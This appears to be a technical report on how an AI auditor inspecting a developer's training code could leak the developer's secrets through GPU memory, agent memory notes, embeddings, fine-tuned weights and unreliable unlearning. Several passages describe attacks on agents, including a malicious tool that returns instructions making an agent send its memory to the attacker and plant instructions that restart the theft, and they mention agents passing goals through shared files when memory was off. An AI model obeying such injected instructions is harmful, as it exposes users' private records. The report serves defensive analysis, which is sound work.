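GPUs have small, fast working areas called local memory. In January 2024, Tyler Sorensen and Heidy Khlaaf of the security company Trail of Bits disclosed LeftoverLocals, a flaw in some GPUs from Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and Imagination that let a program read what the previous program had left in local memory. They used it to listen in on a language model running on an AMD GPU and reconstruct its answers. They did not find the flaw in the GPUs they tested from NVIDIA, the brand most large data centres use.

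The manufacturers released software updates, and Apple also corrected the processors in its newer devices. AMD announced a mode that clears the memory between programs, but an administrator has to switch it on. An auditor running on its own machine would not have been exposed, since the attack requires a hostile program on the same GPU. On a shared or outdated machine, the developer would want to know that the administrator had installed the fix and turned it on.

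Ordinary computer memory (DRAM) loses its data gradually after the power is cut, because it stores each bit as an electric charge that leaks away. In a cold boot attack, someone quickly restarts the machine, or moves the memory modules to another one, and reads what remains. The firmware company 3mdeb measured this decay on DDR4 and DDR5 modules in *Conclusions from RAM data remanence tests*. At room temperature, most modules held nothing useful after 10 seconds, but one needed about two minutes, so 3mdeb recommends waiting that long before leaving a machine unattended. Shutting down normally and pulling the plug gave practically the same result.

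These measurements don't apply directly to a data centre. Servers normally use error-correcting memory, which 3mdeb could not measure because the firmware overwrites it all at start-up. That overwriting protects the data if the modules stay in the machine, but a thief could move them to a machine that skips it. The tests also did not cover GPU memory, which would hold most of the auditor's cache. Cooling a module also makes its data decay more slowly. An inspection team could allow for all this by leaving the machines unpowered under guard for an hour, which would add little to an inspection.

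Waiting doesn't clear the data if the cache has moved to a solid-state drive, as it can with the 24-hour options. A drive keeps its contents without power for months or years, so someone must erase it, destroy it or rely on encryption. It is safest to keep the cache only in memory, then overwrite the memory and cut the power. Proving to an outsider that the memory was overwritten is harder.

### Inspections that copy activations on purpose

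Some inspections use a model's activations as evidence. An evaluator who suspects that a model behaves differently when it detects a test may want to examine its internal computations. Software for this purpose saves the activations that an ordinary run would discard.

*Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes such a set-up by Pour Demain, a policy think tank in Brussels. McCann-Sayles and Verma wrote it for Tinfoil, which supplied the platform. The developer's model runs inside a trusted execution environment, and vllm-lens, a tool from the UK AI Security Institute, copies out activations as each layer runs. In tests that included GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, the protected hardware slowed this work by 33 to 38%, compared with about 5 to 7% for ordinary runs. Most of the difference came from the way the tool makes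 the processor and GPU communicate, which its developers could improve.

Copies of a model's hidden states can be larger than its KV cache. Llama 3.1 70B's hidden states have 8,192 numbers per token in each of 80 layers, so recording all of them for 100,000 tokens would produce about 131 GB, four times the size of the KV cache.

The copies can also expose either side's secrets. The evaluator may want to keep its test questions private so that the developer cannot train on them, but the developer has the weights and could use SIPIT to recover the questions from any activations left on its machines. The evaluator could learn about the model's architecture, which Anthropic withheld even from METR, from the number of layers and the length of each row. Pour Demain's design restricts and monitors the data that leaves the protected environment. If the evaluator can do its analysis inside and take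 away only a score, neither side has to hand over the activations.

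## What does an agent's memory carry from one inspection to the next?

An auditor agent may write notes during an inspection for use on later visits. The agent chooses what to record, and the most noteworthy thing in the training code may well be the developer's secret method. The agent's software can also automatically load old notes into the model's context, so a note about one developer can appear during the inspection of a rival.

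### How a note returns to the context

Many AI systems use a memory module such as mem0 or Zep to carry information between sessions, according to RAND's *Memory Management, Delete When Able, Encrypt or Purge Stored Prompts and Results*. The simplest memory is a file of notes the agent reads at the start of every session. An agent can also summarise each session and read the latest few summaries. Once the notes no longer fit in the context, the software has to search for the relevant ones.

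It usually searches by meaning, using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that come out similar for texts with similar meanings. The software stores an embedding for every note. When new text arrives, it computes that text's embedding *q*, compares it with each stored embedding *d*, and copies the notes with the highest scores into the context. A common score is the cosine similarity:

cos(*q*, *d*) = (*q* · *d*) / (|*q*| |*d*|)

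The score is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction.

The model can see its old notes while it writes new ones, so a detail can pass from note to note long after the original message. In *Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026), a small model took notes on 2,795 messages from long conversations. It wrote 967 summaries and facts, and each traced back to an average of 167 messages, either directly or through earlier notes.

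In the running case, suppose the auditor writes "this developer's schedule differs from the usual one in X". A schedule in training code sets how quantities such as the size of each update change during training, and X stands for the step that rivals lack. Without the note, the auditor might mistake the unusual schedule for a violation next time. A month later, the same auditor inspects a rival and opens its schedule file. The file's embedding resembles the note's, so the software copies the note into the auditor's context. The auditor then searches the rival's files for X to check whether its schedule has the same step. If the search runs on the rival's machines, the rival's command log now contains X, even though the auditor returns a correct one-word verdict.

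*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) gives a hypothetical example of a similar leak in a research group. An agent saves one user's preferred crystallography methods in a shared "playbook", then reveals that user's unpublished plans when it summarizes the group's work for another user. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) includes a test scenario in which an agent that uses mem0 for memory stores a confidential revenue forecast on day 1 and draws on it on day 4 to write a report.

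A filter that looks for copied phrases would not reliably stop such leaks, because an agent can pass on the same information in different words. *AgentCollabBench* (2026) classes this as semantic leakage. Standard tests may also miss the problem. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) points out that benchmarks cannot detect information crossing from one session to another if they reset the agent's context between tasks.

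### Experiments on extracting stored records

In MEXTRA, a 2025 attack, an attacker who can only send messages to an agent writes them so that the agent retrieves private records from its memory and repeats them. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes ADAM, a 2026 attack that uses the agent's answers to estimate what else is in memory and adapts its questions accordingly.

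Attacks like MEXTRA steal other people's records from a memory that several users share. Large providers now keep each user's memory separate, which blocks these attacks. *Isolated but Exposed* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows another route, through the outside tools that agents use. A malicious tool first returns an instruction to call it again with the whole conversation attached. Its later replies contain only text on topics the attacker wants to explore. The agent's software looks up the notes in memory closest to each topic, and the agent sends them to the tool. The tool can also plant an instruction in the agent's memory that restarts the theft in a later session.

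Gao and colleagues tested this on a memory of 200 medical records. After 200 user requests that involved the tool, they had extracted 80.0% of the records from an agent running GPT-5-mini, 75.5% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 69.0% with a DeepSeek model. MEXTRA, adapted to work through a tool, extracted 3.0% from the GPT-5-mini agent. When the new attack could restart itself, it extracted 47.0% after 20 requests. Its success rose with the number of records the agent fetched at a time, from about 60% with two to 90.5% with six.

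An inspected developer would be well placed to try this, because it supplies the files the auditor reads and perhaps the server that delivers them. Each of the ten file reads in the running case would give it a chance to insert an instruction. If the auditor keeps one memory for all its inspections, a rival could collect notes on every developer the auditor has visited.

Newer models are still vulnerable. *Is it my preference?* (2026) reports attacks through posts on a community site that the agent reads. With 125 later requests for each type of sensitive information, leakage rates ranged from 44% to 95% for GPT-5.6-Luna and from 78% to 100% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

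Agents can also reveal secrets when nobody attacks them. In *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) wrote 288 cases in which a sensitive fact emerges only from several sessions together. One session might contain the date of an appointment, another its booking code, and a third a directory entry showing that the code means counselling at a particular clinic. The agent then received an ordinary task that did not require the sensitive fact, and was told not to volunteer private information unnecessarily. Across six memory systems, it stated the whole fact in at least two of three attempts in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases. The model that wrote the answers had only 9 billion parameters, so a stronger one might behave differently. Even so, an auditor could not protect the developer just by checking each note for secrets before saving it, because several notes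 can together reveal a secret that none of them contains alone.

Shortening an agent's notes helps protect some kinds of secret. In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) hid random codes in 500 chat histories and tried to make an agent reveal them. With Google's Gemma 3 12B, they recovered 73% of the codes on average when the memory held the original messages and 29% when it held only key facts. The agent's ability to answer useful questions about the user fell only slightly. However, a summary drops a random code because it looks unimportant, and would probably keep an unusual training method because it looks important. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their codes differ from the meaningful facts people would want to delete.

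### Text from embeddings alone

If a contractor offers to delete the text of its notes and keep only the embeddings, the embeddings could still hold what the notes said. An embedding looks like a list of meaningless numbers, but it is large enough to store a short note. The model that Ameur and colleagues used produces 384 numbers per text. At four bytes each, that is 1,536 bytes, several times the size of a 300-character note.

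Vec2Text, an earlier tool for reversing embeddings, guesses a text, computes the guess's embedding, compares it with the stolen one and corrects the guess. *Ghost Vectors* (2026) used it on embeddings that a database had marked as deleted but not erased. A single step took about 31 milliseconds per record, so an attacker could process 10,000 notes in about five minutes. That step reached 98.4% of the quality that further steps could achieve, which does not mean that it recovered 98.4% of the text.

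An attacker who can already narrow down the possibilities has an easier task. Ameur and colleagues planted 35 secrets in conversations, such as a new door code, and deleted the messages in the ordinary way. For each secret, they compared the remaining embeddings with the true sentence and 99 false versions containing other numbers and names. The true sentence was the closest match for 26 of the 35 secrets, while random guessing would usually have found none. A rival with a shortlist of methods the developer might be using could run the same kind of test.

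The risk grows if the auditor indexes the code itself for search. Splitting the developer's 100,000 tokens into 500-token pieces would produce 200 embeddings that together cover every file.

### Why deleting one entry may fail

Suppose the developer asks the contractor to delete the note about X. The agent may already have used that note to write a summary of the month's inspections, and the summary may have influenced a guide to unusual training schedules. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) points out that deleting a prompt or session through a model provider's API does not remove information that the model has reused or rephrased elsewhere.

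The deleted note may also survive in a backup or in database space not yet overwritten, and many search indexes hide its embedding instead of erasing it. Ameur and colleagues found that the delete operation in mem0 version 2.2.1 writes the old text into a history table.

The table shows how many of the 35 secrets each method left exposed to a thief who took all the files and the current encryption keys after a deletion.

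| Deletion method | Exact secret in readable notes | Exact secret in raw file data | True sentence identified from embeddings | Secret or its topic recovered by any route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deletion of the message | 14 | 35 | 26 | 35 |
| Erasing a separate key for the message | 14 | 0 | 8 | 22 |
| Making the message and everything written from it unreadable | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A larger model copied secrets into its notes more often. In a second experiment with 71 secrets, 70 remained recoverable after ordinary deletion and 67 after erasing the message's own key. Chen and colleagues found a lower figure, about 20%, after deleting only the original message. They counted only exact codes that the agent repeated when asked, and their summaries had already dropped most of the codes. In both experiments, nothing remained recoverable once the researchers had also dealt with the derived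 notes.

Few memory systems delete old notes outright. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, finds that the most common approach to forgetting is to make old notes gradually less likely to come up in searches, though a well-matched query can still retrieve them. Forgetting can also fail without producing an error. In *SuperLocalMemory 4.0*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) withdrew an earlier claim about their system, which spreads its memory over six databases as well as vector and graph copies. A forgetting function ran on every fact but had no effect because it looked for a column in the wrong table.

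Ameur and colleagues solve this by treating everything the model saw while writing a note as a source of that note. Each note's key depends on the keys of all its sources, so destroying one source's key makes every later note that depends on it unreadable, including copies in old backups. However, their analysis only covers a thief who arrives after the deletion, and a host that copied the keys earlier could still read everything.

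This method also deletes many harmless notes. If a note has *f* sources and users delete a random fraction *p* of all sources, the probability that the note survives is about (1 − *p*)^*f*. Deleting 1% of the messages made 73.0% of the notes unreadable when the larger model summarised whole sessions, and 3.8% when it took notes on only four messages at a time.

The same formula applies to lessons that an auditor draws from several inspections. If a lesson comes from inspecting ten developers, and each has a 20% chance of demanding deletion, the lesson has a 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, chance of surviving. If every developer demands deletion, as rivals probably would, the auditor keeps no lessons.

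RAND advises disabling, encrypting or purging stored memory when it is no longer needed. Purging means finding every copy, and encryption leaves derived notes readable unless they are encrypted too. Disabling memory before the inspection avoids both problems, but switching off the official memory feature may not be enough to do that. The survey of memory security describes agents that passed goals to later agents through shared files when their memory interface was off. The operator would also have to remove or reset every other place the auditor can write to.

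### The case for an auditor that remembers

A verifier has good reason to want the notes, because some violations show up only over several visits. For example, a developer's records of computing use might dip just before every inspection, or a file might disappear after the auditor asks about it. Suppose the verifier initially thinks there is a 2% chance that a developer is cheating, and each visit turns up an independent sign that is twice as likely if the developer is cheating. One visit raises the probability to about 4%, which hardly justifies an accusation, and an auditor that forgets everything between visits reaches the same 4% every time. An auditor that remembers all the signs from five visits can multiply the odds by 2⁵ = 32, which raises the probability to about 40%.

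The verifier can keep the verdicts, which preserves some of this evidence. Five "unsure" verdicts in a row would be a warning, but they would not show whether the auditor had the same doubt each time.

Memory can also benefit the developer. An auditor that remembers why an odd-looking file was harmless can avoid raising the same false alarm again. If it has learned from its mistakes elsewhere, it may also need to read fewer files to reach a verdict.

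Experiments on everyday tasks support part of this case. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the agent's answers averaged 0.94 out of 3 for helpfulness when it had no history, and 1.68 to 1.82 when it had a memory. With a memory, it also refused far fewer requests. But its task completion rate rose only from 12.8% to between 13.5% and 20.1%. The tasks included writing messages and making packing lists, so the results give little indication of how much memory would improve an inspection.

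### Separate memories and reviewed lessons

Giving the auditor a separate memory for each inspected party would preserve most of the benefit of repeat visits and keep the note about X out of the rival's inspection. The auditor could still notice changes at one developer, but not patterns across several, such as the same undeclared code appearing at two companies.

The software also has to enforce the separation. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a system whose rules barred low-trust agents from reading another group's records. But an agent could fetch such a record by its identifier, because the software checked which customer owned the record and ignored the agent's group and trust level. The developers fixed the fault on 31 May 2026, and 36 further attempts to fetch such records failed. The separation would depend less on such checks if the records were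 kept in separate databases with separate keys, on machines that run one inspection at a time.

Even perfect separation would not stop the attack that Gao and colleagues demonstrated, which steals a user's own memory through a tool. An outside search service could obtain the developer's secrets this way. The developer could use the same attack to read the auditor's notes about the developer, which might reveal what the verifier suspects and where it plans to look next.

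Another compromise is to let the auditor carry general lessons from one party to the next, but only after the party each lesson came from has reviewed it. This could work for lessons about the auditor's own errors, such as "check the units before reporting excess computation". The developer would strike out the note about X. It might also strike out a lesson that would help the auditor catch a trick the developer uses, so the verifier would need some way to challenge a deletion. A developer also cannot judge what its lesson could reveal when combined with other parties' lessons, because it is not allowed to see them. Yang and colleagues' cases show how harmless-looking pieces can reveal a secret together.

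*DP-MemView* (2026) instead limits how much protected details in memory can influence an agent's answers over a whole series of exchanges. It uses differential privacy, which in its basic form means that changing a protected detail changes the probability of any output by at most a factor of *e*^ε. With ε = 0.1, that factor is about 1.11, so a rival would learn very little from the auditor's behaviour. But the notes remain on the host's machine, and someone must decide which details to protect. That is difficult when the auditor has only just discovered the secret.

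The developer could also store the auditor's notes about it between inspections. The auditor would encrypt the notes with a key that the verifier holds, leave the encrypted file with the developer and read it again at the next inspection. Neither the developer nor the verifier could read the notes alone, and the verifier would notice if the developer failed to return the file. The auditor would still lose any patterns it had seen across developers. This would protect the developer only if the host kept no copy of the notes or the code after the auditor finished.

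## What enters the weights if inspection data is used for training, and can it be taken out?

If the auditor's operator trains a model on the inspection, the developer's method may end up spread across billions of weights, and nobody can identify which ones hold it. A note about the method is easier to remove because it is in a file that somebody can find and delete. A trained model also tends to end up in more places than a note, since the operator may copy it to other machines, sell access to it or release it.

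### Why a verifier would want to train

When an inspection goes wrong, for example through a false alarm over an unusual but legal schedule, the operator has a reason to train the inspector on that data so it doesn't repeat the error. Real inspections may also reveal kinds of violation that nobody had imagined. Engineers can instead write fake violations into open-source code and train on those, which exposes no secrets but covers only tricks they already know.

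Some makers of coding assistants already train on real use. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the software company Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, this way. Cursor collects billions of tokens of user interactions, turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts the weights, then tests and deploys the new version, all in about five hours. In a comparison on live users, the model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

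During training, Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. Cursor had to change the reward. An auditor could similarly learn to answer "unsure" too often if its operator penalises only wrong answers of "true" and "false".

### Three routes into the weights

Fine-tuning the auditor on transcripts of its inspections is the most direct way for inspection data to enter the weights. Training adjusts the weights to make a target text more probable. The target may be the whole transcript, including the developer's code, or only the auditor's replies, with the code as input.

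Inspection data could also enter the weights as reward data in reinforcement learning, where the model's answers are scored and training makes highly rated answers more likely. Operators often train a separate reward model to predict the scores, so the developer's code could enter the weights of both models. *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (2024) examined each stage of this process. According to the summary in *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?* (Salerno, Al-Kaswan and Izadi, 2025), it found that models memorised data from the reward stages at a much lower rate than their original training data.

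The operator may also train a successor on the auditor's outputs. A promise not to train on the developer's code might not cover those outputs, and a filter for copied code would let them through. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that even a filter for meaning may not be enough, because a student model can pick up a teacher's behavioural traits from outputs that look unrelated to them. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) notes that this works mainly when both models start from the same weights, as an auditor and its successor might. But a behavioural trait is much simpler than a training method with several exact steps. The auditor's plain reasoning is the bigger danger, because when the auditor explains why a method is legal, it also explains the method.

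### Do deployed models learn while they work?

In 2026, models in ordinary use still had fixed weights. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes the dominant approach as offline, so deployed models learn nothing from their interactions. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) write in *Position* that agents trained by reinforcement learning typically stop learning once deployed, and argue that they should keep learning.

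Composer fits this description only narrowly. Each user talks to a fixed version of the model, but one user's activity in the morning can affect the version everyone gets in the evening. Research systems go further. *CLaaS* (2026) presents a system that loads weight updates into a running server. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model with 27 billion weights edited some of its own weights and improved its score on held-out maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Each session started again from the original weights, and the newspaper found no independent replication.

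An inspected developer therefore can't assume that the inspector's weights will stay fixed. It needs an agreement that requires this, and some way to check.

### Planted strings and exposure

To measure memorisation, researchers plant made-up secrets called canaries, such as random codes, in the training data and look for them in the finished model. *The Secret Sharer* (2018) introduced a test based on this idea and applied it to Smart Compose, Google's system for completing sentences in emails.

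A model may have partly memorised a code without ever writing it out. The test therefore measures how high the model ranks the true code among all the codes it could have been:

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank)

Suppose the developer hides five random hexadecimal digits in a comment in its training code. There are 16⁵ = 2²⁰ possible strings, or about a million. Someone with access to the model's probabilities can rank them by the probability the model assigns to each in that position. The true string's exposure is 20 minus the base-2 logarithm of its rank, so it is 20 bits if the string ranks first and 10 bits if it ranks 1,024th. For a model not trained on the string, the chance of an exposure of at least 10 bits is only 1 in 1,024, so high exposure for several planted strings would be strong evidence that somebody had trained the model on the file.

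Low exposure would prove much less. In experiments at OpenAI, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (*Unmasking the Secret Code*, 2026) fine-tuned models to give answers that contained a four-digit code. When the code was also visible in the input, 64 appearances in training left gpt-oss-20b with a median exposure below 1.2 bits, out of a possible 13.29, because the model had learned to copy the code and did not need to memorize it. When they blacked out the code in the input, 16 appearances were enough to reach the maximum.

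A well-meaning operator could therefore increase memorisation by stripping the developer's files from the transcripts before training but leaving in the auditor's reasoning about X. The model would then have to produce X without seeing it, which is the condition that led to the most memorisation. Methods may behave differently from random codes, but stripping the input is not a safe precaution by itself.

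Exposure also depends on the rest of the training run. Schwarzschild and colleagues moved a code's eight appearances from the first fifth of training to the last fifth. With a constant learning rate (the size of each weight update), this raised median exposure from 3.68 to 13.29 bits. When the learning rate shrank during training, it lowered the median from 8.76 to 1.32 bits. Adding other canaries that appeared more often raised the exposure of codes with four appearances from 3.36 to 13.29 bits. A number of repetitions that is safe in one run may therefore be unsafe in another.

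### How much text comes back out

Salerno and colleagues fine-tuned StarCoder2, a family of code models, on 20,000 Java files. They gave each model 100 tokens from one of the files and checked whether it reproduced the next 50 exactly. The models could already complete some passages before fine-tuning, perhaps because Java code is repetitive. The table shows the increase in percentage points over that baseline after three passes through the data.

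| Copies of the passage in the training set | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion | 15 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| 2 | 17.2 | 18.1 | 27.7 |
| 3 | 32.9 | 34.8 | 41.7 |
| More than 3 | 36.8 | 32.9 | 30.9 |

Salerno and colleagues conclude that smaller models leak more fine-tuning data, but their figures show this only for passages with more than three copies. With fewer copies, the largest model leaked the most. A longer prompt also helped the attacker. Given 250 tokens instead of 100, the largest model completed 88.8% of the most repeated passages, 47.4 percentage points above its baseline.

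Repetition would be hard to avoid in the running example. A raw log of the auditor's ten calls contains the first file ten times and the last file once. An operator could reduce this by training only on the final call, but the developer would probably still have most of the same code at the next inspection, so each visit would add another copy.

Reproduction also depends on the kind of text. Among passages with three copies, the largest model reproduced 195 of 284 licence notices (69%) but only 88 of 223 pieces of code logic (39%). The developer cares about the logic, so an average over all kinds of text would overstate the risk of the model reproducing it.

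Many operators would use LoRA, a cheaper form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. For a weight matrix *W*₀ with *d* rows and *k* columns, the new weights are

*W* = *W*₀ + α*BA*

where *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns, and α sets the size of the change. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and *r* = 16, training adjusts about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

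Researchers disagree about how much LoRA limits memorisation. *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (Wang and Li, 2025) found that a small GPT-2 model paraphrased its training data in more than half of its outputs after full fine-tuning on data with 20 copies of each text, while LoRA kept copying close to zero. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) planted email addresses and phone numbers in LoRA training data for four models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. They extracted at least half of the secrets that appeared 10 times from two of the models, and at least half of those that appeared 50 times from a third.

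The attacks explain at least part of the difference. Wang and Li let the models write freely and looked for copied text, while Noor and colleagues supplied the exact words that came before each secret. A rival would know roughly how training code begins, so its attack would fall somewhere between the two. Small details of training matter too. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026) reports that joining several examples into one long sequence greatly reduced memorisation under LoRA. *Impact of Fine-Tuning Methods on Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) found consistently low memorisation in methods that train only a kind of artificial prompt and leave the model's weights unchanged.

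A rival can extract more if it contributes to the training data. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), an attacker planted 100 examples in a shared training set and later extracted about 6% to 7.5% of the proprietary data almost word for word from models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Enlarging the training set from 2,500 to 10,000 examples made little difference. If an auditor were trained on all its inspections, every inspected party would have this opportunity, because each would supply some of the training files.

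### A method without its text

If the model can write a working version of the developer's method with different variable names, a rival can use that version and the developer has lost its advantage. A search for copied text would not detect the leak.

Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, measured functional memorisation by running the code. They took functions from a model's training data and gave the model only each function's name, its inputs and some of the preceding code. A coding agent then ran the original and the model's version on about ten test inputs. They counted a function as memorised if the two versions behaved the same on at least 80% of the inputs, the wording differed, and a version of the model from before that stage of training failed the same test. The last condition matters because a good programmer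 or model can often guess an ordinary function without having seen it.

Between 0.3% and 3.4% of functions met all the conditions. In one case, the model reproduced fixed values for particular cities inside a completely restructured program. For the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, text comparison missed 92.2% of the functions that this test caught. Functions whose logic the models had memorised had an average of 83 variants in the training data, compared with 14 for functions that the models reproduced in neither form.

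These percentages come from late stages of original training on huge collections of code, so they don't predict the effect of fine-tuning on a few inspections. The later training may also have made the models better programmers in general, which would inflate the results. The test is also narrower than the developer's concern, because a rival would not know the function's name and would more likely ask the model how to improve a training schedule. An answer that included X would reveal the secret even if it contained no code.

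### Limiting what training can learn

Differential privacy, which limits how far a protected detail can change an agent's answers, can also limit how far any one training record can change a model. Take two training sets, *D* and *D*′, that differ in one record. A training procedure *M* satisfies the guarantee if, for every set *S* of possible outcomes,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ

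In differential privacy, a smaller ε gives stronger protection, and δ is a small allowance for exceeding the limit ε sets. The usual method, DP-SGD, caps the size of each example's gradient (the change it would make to the weights) and adds random noise to the sum of the gradients.

Noor and colleagues extracted no secrets from any of their four models when they trained them with differential privacy (ε = 5, δ = 0.00001), even secrets that appeared 50 times. Capping the gradients without adding noise was less effective, raising the number of copies at which they could extract half the secrets from 10 to 50 in one model and from 10 to 20 in another. The noise made all the models less useful, though some lost more than others.

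The mathematical guarantee is far weaker than these results suggest. With ε = 5, an outcome may already be *e*⁵ ≈ 148 times as likely with the record as without it. If the same secret appears in *k* records, the inequality has to be applied *k* times, which turns the factor into *e*^(*k*ε) and the allowance into

δ × (1 + *e*^ε + *e*^(2ε) + … + *e*^((*k*−1)ε))

For two copies, the factor is about 22,000 and the allowance is 0.0015. For three, the allowance is 0.22. For four, it is about 33, and since no probability exceeds 1, the inequality no longer sets any limit. The good result at 50 copies therefore shows only that the attacks Noor and colleagues tried failed, and a better attack might succeed.

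A training method leaves traces in many files, including settings, tests and comments. The operator could restore the guarantee by treating everything from one developer as a single record. But the training set would then contain only one record per inspected developer, perhaps a few dozen in all, and enough noise to hide any one of them would also hide much of what the auditor could learn from the rest. The auditor also could not learn to recognise a violation that only one developer has committed, because mathematically that violation is as much the developer's secret as X is.

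### Retraining without the data

The surest way to remove the developer's data is to discard the trained model, return to the copy saved before training, and train again without that data. If the operator used LoRA and kept the added weights in a separate file, deleting that file restores the earlier model. Repeating the fine-tuning is also affordable. Salerno and colleagues' runs took between 25 hours on two GPUs and 110 hours on six. Retraining a large successor model from scratch would cost far more, giving its owner a strong reason to refuse.

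SISA training, short for "sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated", reduces the retraining needed to remove data. The operator divides the data into, for example, ten shards, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers by vote. When one developer demands deletion, the operator retrains only the model that used that developer's data, which takes about a tenth of the work of retraining all ten. The operator also adds each shard's data in slices during training and saves the model after each slice, so retraining can start from the last save before the developer's data went in.

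With one shard per developer, the operator could simply drop that developer's model from the vote. However, each model would have learned from only one developer and might judge others badly. The shards also have to be fully separate. If the auditor searched a rival's files for X, the transcript of that inspection contains X, and deleting the first developer's shard leaves X in the rival's.

### Knowledge that comes back

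Approximate unlearning is meant to make an existing model behave as if it had never seen the data, without retraining. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to make the unwanted text less likely.

A model that passes the usual unlearning tests may still retain the removed material. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) reports that unlearning lowered Yi-6B's score on the removed material from 78.9 to 0. Clever prompts could not restore the score, but retraining brought it back to 78.2. *DurableUn* (2026) retrained models on unrelated public data, using only 50 steps on 200 examples of general instructions. The table shows how strongly each model still retained the removed material, where 0 means not at all.

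| Unlearning method | Before the 50 steps | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.028 | 0.436 |
| SalUn | 0.011 | 0.222 |
| SCRUB | 0.037 | 0.113 |
| DurableUn-SAF, the new method | 0.040 | 0.000 |

Rounding a model's weights can have a similar effect. To save memory, operators often round them to 4 bits, which leaves 16 possible values. Suppose the permitted values are 0.1 apart, and unlearning moved a weight from 0.52 to 0.54. Both round to 0.5, so the rounding cancels the change. *LLM Unlearning via Neural Activation Redirection* (2025) cites earlier work in which the amount of "forgotten" knowledge a model retained increased by up to four times after rounding to 8 or 4 bits. However, rounding restored nothing in the Yi-6B test.

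Researchers are still studying why unlearning reverses so easily. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) traces the problem to methods that mostly change the dominant patterns in a model's activations. Light retraining quickly restores those patterns, so the paper proposes changing the minor ones instead.

Newer methods hold up better against some of these tests. *KUDA* (2026) reports no consistent recovery after rounding to 8 or 4 bits. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), 4-bit rounding raised a measure of remembered facts by about 9 points to 28.8 on a collection of news articles but lowered it on a collection of books. In *RepSelect* (2026), neither rounding nor retraining on harmless text restored more than 0.1 points, although fine-tuning on closely related material remained the strongest attack. *BLADE* (2026) had by far the best forgetting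 score in one comparison of eight methods, but retraining the model on the removed material weakened the forgetting.

Retraining on the removed material teaches it to the model again, so recovery in that last kind of test does not by itself show that anything had remained. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) therefore compares the unlearned model with a reference model that never saw the material and gets the same retraining. The result suggests that something had remained only if the unlearned model recovers the material faster than the reference model learns it. In the running case, a rival that lacks the developer's secret code cannot retrain on it, so recovery after training on harmless or related data matters more than recovery after training on the code itself.

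Ordinary later training may make a model less likely to reproduce the code without removing it. Salerno and colleagues tried to extract original training data from the largest StarCoder2 model, and succeeded for 54.9% of passages before fine-tuning and 23.5% after. But *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) describes an experiment in which fine-tuning ChatGPT through its public interface made it reproduce pieces of New York Times articles from its earlier training.

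Newer removal methods have mostly been tested on facts, news, books and hazardous biology, and it is easier to question a model about these than about a training method. Meeus and colleagues tried two techniques for suppressing memorised functions. Training the model to prefer a rewritten version with the same behaviour gave the best trade-off, but this would hide the developer's wording and leave its method available. Both techniques also made the model somewhat worse at its ordinary work.

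### Can anyone prove that the data is gone?

Even if the data were removed perfectly, the developer could not tell this from the weights, because many different training sets can produce the same weights. Each training step adjusts the weights using the average gradient of a batch of examples, so another batch with the same average would produce the same adjustment.

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) describes an attack called forging. Suppose the operator trained on a batch that included the developer's code. The operator can then search its other data for a batch with nearly the same average gradient and enter that batch in the training record instead. A checker who repeats the recorded steps gets almost the same weights and concludes that the code was not used in training. In experiments, the difference between the weights was below 0.0001,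 and larger batches made forging easier. According to the paper, the attack may not defeat every way of checking a training record.

Checkers have to tolerate small differences because the same training run can give slightly different results each time. Attackers can exploit that tolerance. *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (2024) kept most steps of its forged records within 0.001 of the real ones. Another attack in the paper recorded an actual retraining run, so repeating the steps revealed no error. The experiments used small networks, and forging was easier on the smaller ones, so it may be harder on a large language model.

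The attack in the same paper also passed a test that looks only at the model's behaviour, although the operator had not honoured the deletion request. In this test, the data owner plants examples that teach the model an odd response to a trigger, asks for deletion and checks whether the trigger still works. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey, concludes that checks based on weights or training records have a fundamental weakness when the operator is untrustworthy.

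*zkUnlearner* (2025) uses zero-knowledge proofs to show, without revealing the data, that an operator followed a stated unlearning procedure. The paper notes that this proof alone does not prevent forging, since an operator can run the procedure correctly on a dishonestly chosen batch, and it adds measures against this.

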